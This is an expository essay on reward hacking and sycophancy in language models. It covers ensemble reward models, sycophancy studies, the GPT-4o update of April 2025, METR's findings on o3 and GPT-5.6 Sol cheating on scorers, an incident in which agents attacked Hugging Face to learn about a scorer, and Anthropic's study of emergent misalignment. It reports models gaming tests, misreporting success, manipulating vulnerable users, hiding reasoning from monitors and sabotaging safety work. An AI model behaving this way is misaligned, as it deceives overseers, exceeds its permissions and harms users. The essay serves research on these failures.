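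Suppose all five give one answer a score of 3, while four give a second answer 2 and the fifth gives it 12. The second answer wins on average score, by 4 to 3, but loses on lowest score, by 3 to 2. It also loses under the disagreement penalty, because its scores have a variance of 16.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, but in some experiments they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising disagreement among them prevented over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. Averaging their scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

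Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Ensembles helped, especially when their members differed from the start of their training on text, not just in the final stage. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake. The results may differ partly because of Coste and colleagues' gold model. If it shares a mistake with the five proxies trained on its labels, their experiment counts that mistake as correct.

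Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on shared mistakes. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them works as well as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth 1.98. In one of their tests with real reward models, four were worth about 1.5.

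They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, so someone has to check the answers by other means. Suppose every judge adds two points for a confident tone. The scores, and how closely the judges agree, are then exactly what they would be if confident answers really were two points better. The disagreement penalty therefore works only against mistakes that some of the judges avoid. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking when it brings the combined reward closer to the true one, but a shared error prevents averaging from doing so.

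In Afrin and Shihab's own small test, a weak language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing answers by the average of five judges' scores gave a correct one for 10%. No other tested way of combining the scores did clearly better.

A model can also over-optimise a reward that comes from an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to how confidently four evaluator models, including the model itself, answered "Yes" when judging its solutions to maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

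Changing the penalty has not removed the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller divergence without improving the gold score at any given divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reported results more favourable to the penalty. It compared the penalty with a reward for keeping answers varied, which does not refer to the original model. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable. With the alternative, a model of 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at a divergence that had not caused this problem in a smaller or a larger model, so developers could not have relied on one divergence limit for all three.

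### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case of people approving of answers that don't benefit them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for a cause in the human comparisons. The researchers described each pair of answers in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic by 23 features, such as whether an answer matches the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

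Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, re-examined that dataset and two others. They objected that agreement is often right, since a model should agree with a user who says something true. They found only a mild preference for agreement:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
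| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers involved claims that deserved agreement. But when users made wrong moral claims, the more agreeable answer still had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, though it had a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends heavily on who judges the answers and what they are asked to judge.

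A mild preference in the data can have a large effect after training. If a reward model gives even a small bonus for agreement, a policy can increase its reward by agreeing in every answer, and a weak KL penalty does little to prevent this. Finding out whether this happens requires testing trained models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested it on three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first test, the researchers pushed back after the model answered correctly and counted how often it abandoned its answer. In the second, a user described their opinions and asked which of two positions the model supported. The third measured flattery and evasion in personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

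| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
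| Flattery in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers is more responsible for it than people's preferences, and that a remedy aimed only at preference training would come too late. The largest increase in the later stages of training, from 81.8 to 93.5 in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

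This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it from them. But it covers three fairly small models, all trained on fixed sets of comparisons. A company that keeps training a model on new reactions from its users applies a different kind of pressure. Human approval may also have shaped the example answers. If some came from models that had already learned to please people, the new model could have learned the habit by imitating them.

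Many developers now replace the human judge with a language model that follows written criteria, but these criteria can introduce the same bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small model with criteria that either stressed or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, stressing them had increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

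### Misled evaluators and susceptible users

A model can also win approval for work that its judges can't check properly. Training discourages the mistakes that people catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes become harder to see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) looked for the effect in ordinary feedback training, with no reward designed to encourage it. The researchers compared people's evaluations with the known correct answers, before and after training. In the programming task, the trained model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had devised. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. An evaluator could therefore reasonably have concluded that the model was getting better at programming.

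The researchers distinguish this accidental misleading behaviour from cases where somebody deliberately trains a model to mislead people. They warn that a method that detects the deliberate kind may miss the accidental kind.

Paid evaluators have instructions and time to check answers, but the reward can also come from users, for instance through a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied this case by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

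Such a model would be hard to catch by sampling. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Average answer quality would also look good, since 98% of users would have no complaint.

This comes close to Hibbard's concession in 2012 that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. But Williams and Carroll's models exploited a weakness that the researchers had built into the users, whereas Hibbard's machine would create one. Finding people who are easy to please takes much less power than making them so, and a model can do it within a single conversation. Rewarding a system over months for the approval of the same people would encourage both. Either would be a case of a wrong objective under the previous section's working test, because the bad behaviour earns a high score. The experiment shows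 that models can learn in training to exploit such a weakness when it exists, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users would reward this.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later.

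In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a pre-release trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly been trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging a finished system by several measures not used in its training, including fresh human judgements and prompts written to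 provoke failures. Of the checks made before this release, the expert testers' feedback came closest to such a measure.

The episode fits Williams and Carroll's warning about user feedback, although OpenAI made several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is also hard to reconcile with reading Yang and colleagues as showing that feedback hardly matters. Most likely, models learn a good deal of sycophancy early in training, and how much more they learn depends on whose approval developers add to the training signal and how heavily they weight it.

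OpenAI also reported that in some cases a model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured a similar effect in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and counted how often the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points. Placing a conversation with a different invented user there also raised it. A long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increases.

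The grading was automatic, but it matched the majority view of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases. Each model answered only one message per test, so the tests did not measure what happens over weeks of conversation. The profiles did not change the models' training. A model that has already learned to please people may do so more effectively when it knows more about them.

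## 2025–2026: Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

Developers of language models do not always need human judges, who can be flattered or misled. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the model's solution by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code through a set of tests. The model typically receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes passing solutions more likely. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

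A checking program takes little compute to run, applies the same standard to every solution, and isn't affected by a confident tone. It also replaces the learned reward model, whose mistakes about unfamiliar answers caused much of the over-optimisation in earlier experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that people often assume rewards from such programs are robust against reward hacking because the signal is objective.

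But a passed test is still a proxy for working software. Suppose a developer wants a function that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and tests it on 20 of the 10,000 possible pairs. A program that stores the 20 expected answers and returns 0 for everything else passes every test and is wrong about almost all the remaining pairs. More tests would make this kind of cheating harder, but they would not stop a model that can edit the tests so that they always pass, which is a form of wireheading.

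When a grader checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn the same reward if they end in the same number. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and when it is right, training reinforces the invented reasoning that came with the guess.

### METR's findings in 2025

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found leading models exploiting its own scoring programs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) takes most of its examples from o3, an OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure time properly, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

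METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of tasks, and may have missed some cases. The rate was more than 43 times as high, about 30% or more, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass, and seeing it may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

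The CoastRunners boat had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that its behaviour was not what people wanted. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. o3 gave these answers afterwards, so they don't prove that it had considered the user's intention while planning. Still, the ten "no" answers are a small, real example of what Bensinger had described in 2013, a system that knows what people want but isn't guided by that knowledge.

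METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It added four different instructions to the prompt of one task, ran each version 20 times, and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report published by MIRI, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Added instruction | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
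|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 14 |

None of the instructions in the table came close to stopping the cheating. With 20 runs each, differences of two or three runs could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended method increased it. METR thought o3 could probably tell that the Alzheimer's scenario was contrived, and could not rule out that it would behave better if it believed the stakes were real.

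The people who had tried METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in this way. They did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR was testing o3, not training it, so the model's score on METR's tasks was not a reward. METR therefore treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned earlier, probably from similar tasks where cheating had been rewarded.

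Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that better algorithms would find more loopholes. The evidence for language models is mixed. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and *SpecBench* found the opposite. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers a possible reason for the disagreement. Models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, so a more capable model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can do more of them honestly.

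### Penalising the cheating

Developers could have a second model watch for cheating and penalise it. METR warns that this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. Suppose an honest success or an undetected cheat gets a reward of 1, and a detected cheat gets −1. If honest attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, their average reward is 0.3. If the monitor catches 90% of blatant cheats and 20% of subtle ones, blatant cheats average −0.8 and subtle ones 0.6. Training would eliminate the blatant cheats and favour the subtle ones over honest work.

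Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI saw something like this in training when they monitored the notes that models write while working through a problem, known as the *chain of thought*. Models sometimes wrote openly about cheating in these notes. When the researchers used the monitor's judgements as part of the reward, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and go on cheating.

METR prefers to use a monitor to find the exploit and then repair the scoring program, instead of punishing the model. In the example above, both kinds of cheat would then earn no reward, and honest work would earn the most. This works only for exploits that somebody has found. When the developers of the Chinese Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

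### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. An evaluation score is a proxy for ability, and people use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR's main score is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

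| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The gap comes from how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks could lie beyond the horizon, on it or well within it.

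Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but never tried, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It relied mostly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

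This is an odd case of Goodhart's law because the model, not METR, did the optimising, by searching for ways to raise its score during each attempt. A score can therefore become a target even when the evaluator keeps the test out of training.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people's sessions with coding agents and found agents that falsely claimed success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of the records as severe cases.

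METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment in its own use of the model, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

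However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Sol, found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Only the first would be reassuring, and the number of such remarks doesn't show which happened.

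### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a *flag*. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI says the incident was driven mainly by an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

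In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of these had joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the intended flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate,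 and they attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Ninety-seven of the agents showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and noted that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

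As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The incident is more worrying than a theft of answers would have been, because it suggests that a stricter scorer is not enough. A stricter scorer rules out easy cheats, but it also gives a persistent agent a reason to investigate or tamper with the scorer. These agents had that reason because they mistakenly believed the scorer was stricter than it was.

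The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky strategies as they put in more reasoning effort. In the same report, OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. Developers want an agent to keep trying when a problem is hard, but an agent can have trouble telling a hard problem from an impossible one.

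The working test for telling a wrong objective from a wrongly learned one depends on how this behaviour scored in training, and some evidence suggests it scored well. Huckins (2026) writes in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that, according to OpenAI's report, the models had been "inadvertently trained to cheat" and to communicate with each other. Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for over two months while OpenAI continued to train them. If those exploits earned reward, the objective was wrong, and this was outer misalignment.

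Some of the behaviour doesn't fit that account. Several agents ran experiments to help other agents, even though doing so was likely to end their own attempts. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed, as some of them did. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training could explain the behaviour, which would then be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

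The investigation also does not establish learned-objective drift, because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The incident therefore does not fit cleanly into either category. Most plausibly, faulty rewards taught the agents to cheat, and they then cheated far beyond the tasks where cheating had been rewarded.

### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether a faulty reward can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They either trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests or described the cheats in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where these cheats would work. One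 cheat made the program stop early and report that every test had passed.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its results worsened on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. It deceived people and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers had it work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

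Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, where they told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

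This is compatible with METR's finding that instructions hardly affected o3's cheating, because METR changed the prompt after o3 had already learned to cheat, whereas Anthropic changed it during training and did not expect the cheating to stop. Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding it for forbidden cheating makes it more like the sort of character who would also lie and sabotage. If the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats is just following instructions. Rogero gives a similar account but says that researchers still don't understand well why the method works.

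Both a wrong objective and a wrongly learned one occurred in the same model. The training objective was wrong because it rewarded cheating on the tests. Sabotaging research, however, earned nothing in training. The reward stayed the same while the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks changed, which is what learned-objective drift would look like. The models with and without permission cheated about equally often, so no one could have told from their training scores which one would go on to sabotage research.

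The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that made cheating possible, so ordinary training might produce much less of it. But the tasks were real, and nobody rewarded the model for sabotage or deception. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found a related effect when they trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some also gave harmful responses unrelated to cheating.

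Rewards can also spread less sinister habits. Rogero recounts that in 2026, OpenAI traced several models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train other models, which picked up the habit.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to measuring a change in what a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what a grading program would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is a difficult result for anyone who takes Turner's essay to mean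 that trained systems will not seek reward, although Turner explicitly left open what happens to models that learn from text first. Because the researchers gave o3 its beliefs artificially, the result may not show how it weighs a grader against a user in ordinary work.

Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several, and Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of gaps in it. That paper found that common remedies can leave this kind of misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. Training on human feedback had failed in much the same way in Anthropic's study.

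## 2022–2026: Whether the smiling-faces scenario still describes the risk

Coding agents have cheated on tests, but they seldom misunderstand what people ask for. A current language model can explain why filling the galaxy with molecular smileys would be bad, which no program could do when Hibbard and Yudkowsky began arguing. Several researchers have therefore asked whether the scenario still describes the main danger from AI or a problem that machine learning has since solved.

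### Asking GPT-4 what people value

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that one part of the alignment problem now looked easier than Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares had suggested. That part is specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. His evidence was OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a similar model as the function, by describing an outcome to it and asking how good that outcome was.

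He argued that a machine can understand human values and still be useless as a function, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer, whereas GPT-4 answered anyone who asked. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

Barnett's evidence for what MIRI had expected included the outcome pump and a 2017 talk by Soares. In the talk, Soares retold the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In a simpler version of his argument a year after his post, Barnett wrote that people on the forum LessWrong around 2015 feared an AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually don't treat instructions that way.

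Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty lay in a machine's goals, not its understanding, a point he repeated in his 2024 note on the outcome pump. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings, which would not bring anyone much closer to a perpetual motion machine.

Bensinger argued that training might correct beliefs more reliably than preferences, because a flaw in reasoning causes mistakes in many subjects at once, while a machine with bad preferences can be just as good at physics or economics. One commenter answered that developers decide what to reward, so they can penalise bad conduct as readily as bad predictions. Bensinger's counterexample was a machine trained to maximise diamonds that wants to calculate digits of pi instead. If it believes that making diamonds now will serve its own goal later, it earns the same reward as a machine that wants diamonds.

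That is a serious objection to trusting training, but Barnett had deliberately set aside the problem of making a machine pursue the function. Soares addressed Barnett's claim more directly. He thought the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that a system could match people on ethical dilemmas without being able to do this. When Barnett asked whether ordinary people could do it, Soares said they could not, at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a machine at whatever they would conclude after long reflection. He thought pointing it at a language model's representation of those people would probably turn out worse, because small errors about how people reflect could greatly change the result.

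One commenter complained that the standard seemed to have moved. Throwing a mother from a burning building and flooding a room are crude mistakes, so they are odd examples if the real worry is subtle errors that appear only under superhuman optimisation. The older texts give Barnett some support. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that no set of training data could fully convey a category such as "good". Deep learning has made such categories much easier to convey than they looked in 2008, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not expected GPT-4.

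Much of the argument made little progress because people were discussing three different abilities. The first is understanding what people value, as a good novelist does. The second is supplying a function that another program can query for a verdict on any outcome. The third is supplying a function whose verdicts stay sensible when a powerful optimiser searches for the outcomes that function rates most highly. GPT-4 is good evidence that the first is achievable before superintelligence, decent evidence that the second is, and little evidence either way about the third.

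Research on feedback training is discouraging on that point. Gao and colleagues' reward models failed under enough optimisation, as did the four language models that judged maths solutions, which match Barnett's idea even more closely.

Bensinger also doubted that a queryable function would help much. He pointed out that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers can build a language model into a system and give it the full context, while a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and is far too slow to consult about every step. But a clever enough caller could mislead either of them, which is the weakness that matters here.

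A better understanding of the world might not make good goals more likely, because it also makes bad goals easier to represent. Suppose a learning program is more likely to learn simple goals, and each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chance of being learned. If "what people value" takes 40 bits and "what people approve of" takes 30, the program is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to learn approval. A richer model of the world might reduce these figures to 20 and 10 bits, which would make both goals much easier to specify but leave the ratio unchanged. Another commenter made this argument without the figures, and pointed out that nobody knows how the real figures compare.

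When pressed for a concrete design, Barnett suggested training an agent on a language model's judgements of its results. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of producing a safe AI of about human level, though it would still need a solution to inner misalignment. For a superintelligence he wanted further oversight, partly because a human-level specification of values might have "weird bugs" when something optimised it to the extreme. Barnett and Soares therefore largely agreed on the point most relevant to the smiling-faces scenario.

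Agents from 2025 and 2026 complicate Barnett's later summary. o3 still planned to cheat when METR told it not to, so language models don't always do what users mean. But o3 is a poor match for Mickey Mouse's broom, because it had not taken its instructions too literally.

### Drawing a face and maximising a face

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had questioned the fragility of value on other grounds in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky's examples of fragility involve leaving out one thing, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a human face and forgetting part of it. A person writing the description by hand might well forget something, but image models learn faces from photographs and draw them with noses even though nobody specified noses. If machines learn values the same way, they might get values slightly wrong rather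 than leave out something essential.

Soares replied that this tests the wrong thing, because the worrying image is the one a system rates as most face-like. A *generative adversarial network*, in which two networks train against each other, illustrates the point. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Running the generator produces a fairly typical face, but searching for the image that the discriminator scores highest may produce something that resembles no face at all.

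Suppose the generator produces one bizarre pattern in every billion images, and the discriminator rates that pattern above every real face. Someone who inspected a million images would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it, and would reasonably conclude that the system had learned what faces look like. But a program that successfully searched for the highest-scoring image would return the pattern every time.

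Researchers had already found such patterns. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images to score highly on networks that recognised objects well, keeping and altering the best images in each generation. Many of these images looked like static or abstract stripes to a person, but the networks labelled them as familiar objects, often with more than 99% confidence.

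Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate category, as one might add smileys to the training set with the label "not a smile". This made a network that recognised a thousand kinds of object much harder to fool. But after 15 rounds of retraining a network that classified handwritten digits, they could still find new images that fooled it.

Later networks do better. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a classifier trained to label pictures correctly even after an adversary had made the worst possible small change to them. Altering a blurry starting image to raise this classifier's score for "dog" produced a recognisable dog, so maximising a learned concept does not have to produce static. But the researchers limited how far each image could move from its starting point, which already had the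 rough colours and layout of the class, so a search without those limits would be a harder test.

Image generators provide a more recent example. Black and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a generator according to another model's rating of how well its pictures matched a description. When the description asked for a certain number of animals, the generator sometimes learned to draw garbled writing that resembled the number instead of the right number of animals. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a newer generator. Without a KL penalty, training on a score for human preference made the pictures less varied. With the penalty, the generator could reach similar scores and keep its variety, although training took longer.

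The generator in the 2023 experiment had learned what animals look like before it was trained on the reward. It retained that knowledge, but the reward training led it to produce something else. Grace's observation is therefore a good reply to the argument that a learned concept will leave out something essential, but it doesn't show that the concept is safe to maximise.

Her defenders reasonably reply that alignment may not require a concept that stays accurate under every possible search. A generator that draws typical faces is useful, and nobody needs it to find the most face-like image possible. But many AI systems do search for high scores. For example, if developers stop correcting the critic that estimates future reward while the policy goes on learning, the policy may find behaviour that the critic rates highly but that achieves nothing. Language models fall in between, because learning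 to predict text resembles drawing typical faces, whereas later training on rewards resembles searching for the most face-like one.

### Rewards from people's happiness and distress

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that future agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, and Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They proposed basing rewards on measurable signals in the world, such as exam results or profits. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit a user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might base the reward on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use this to adjust the reward.

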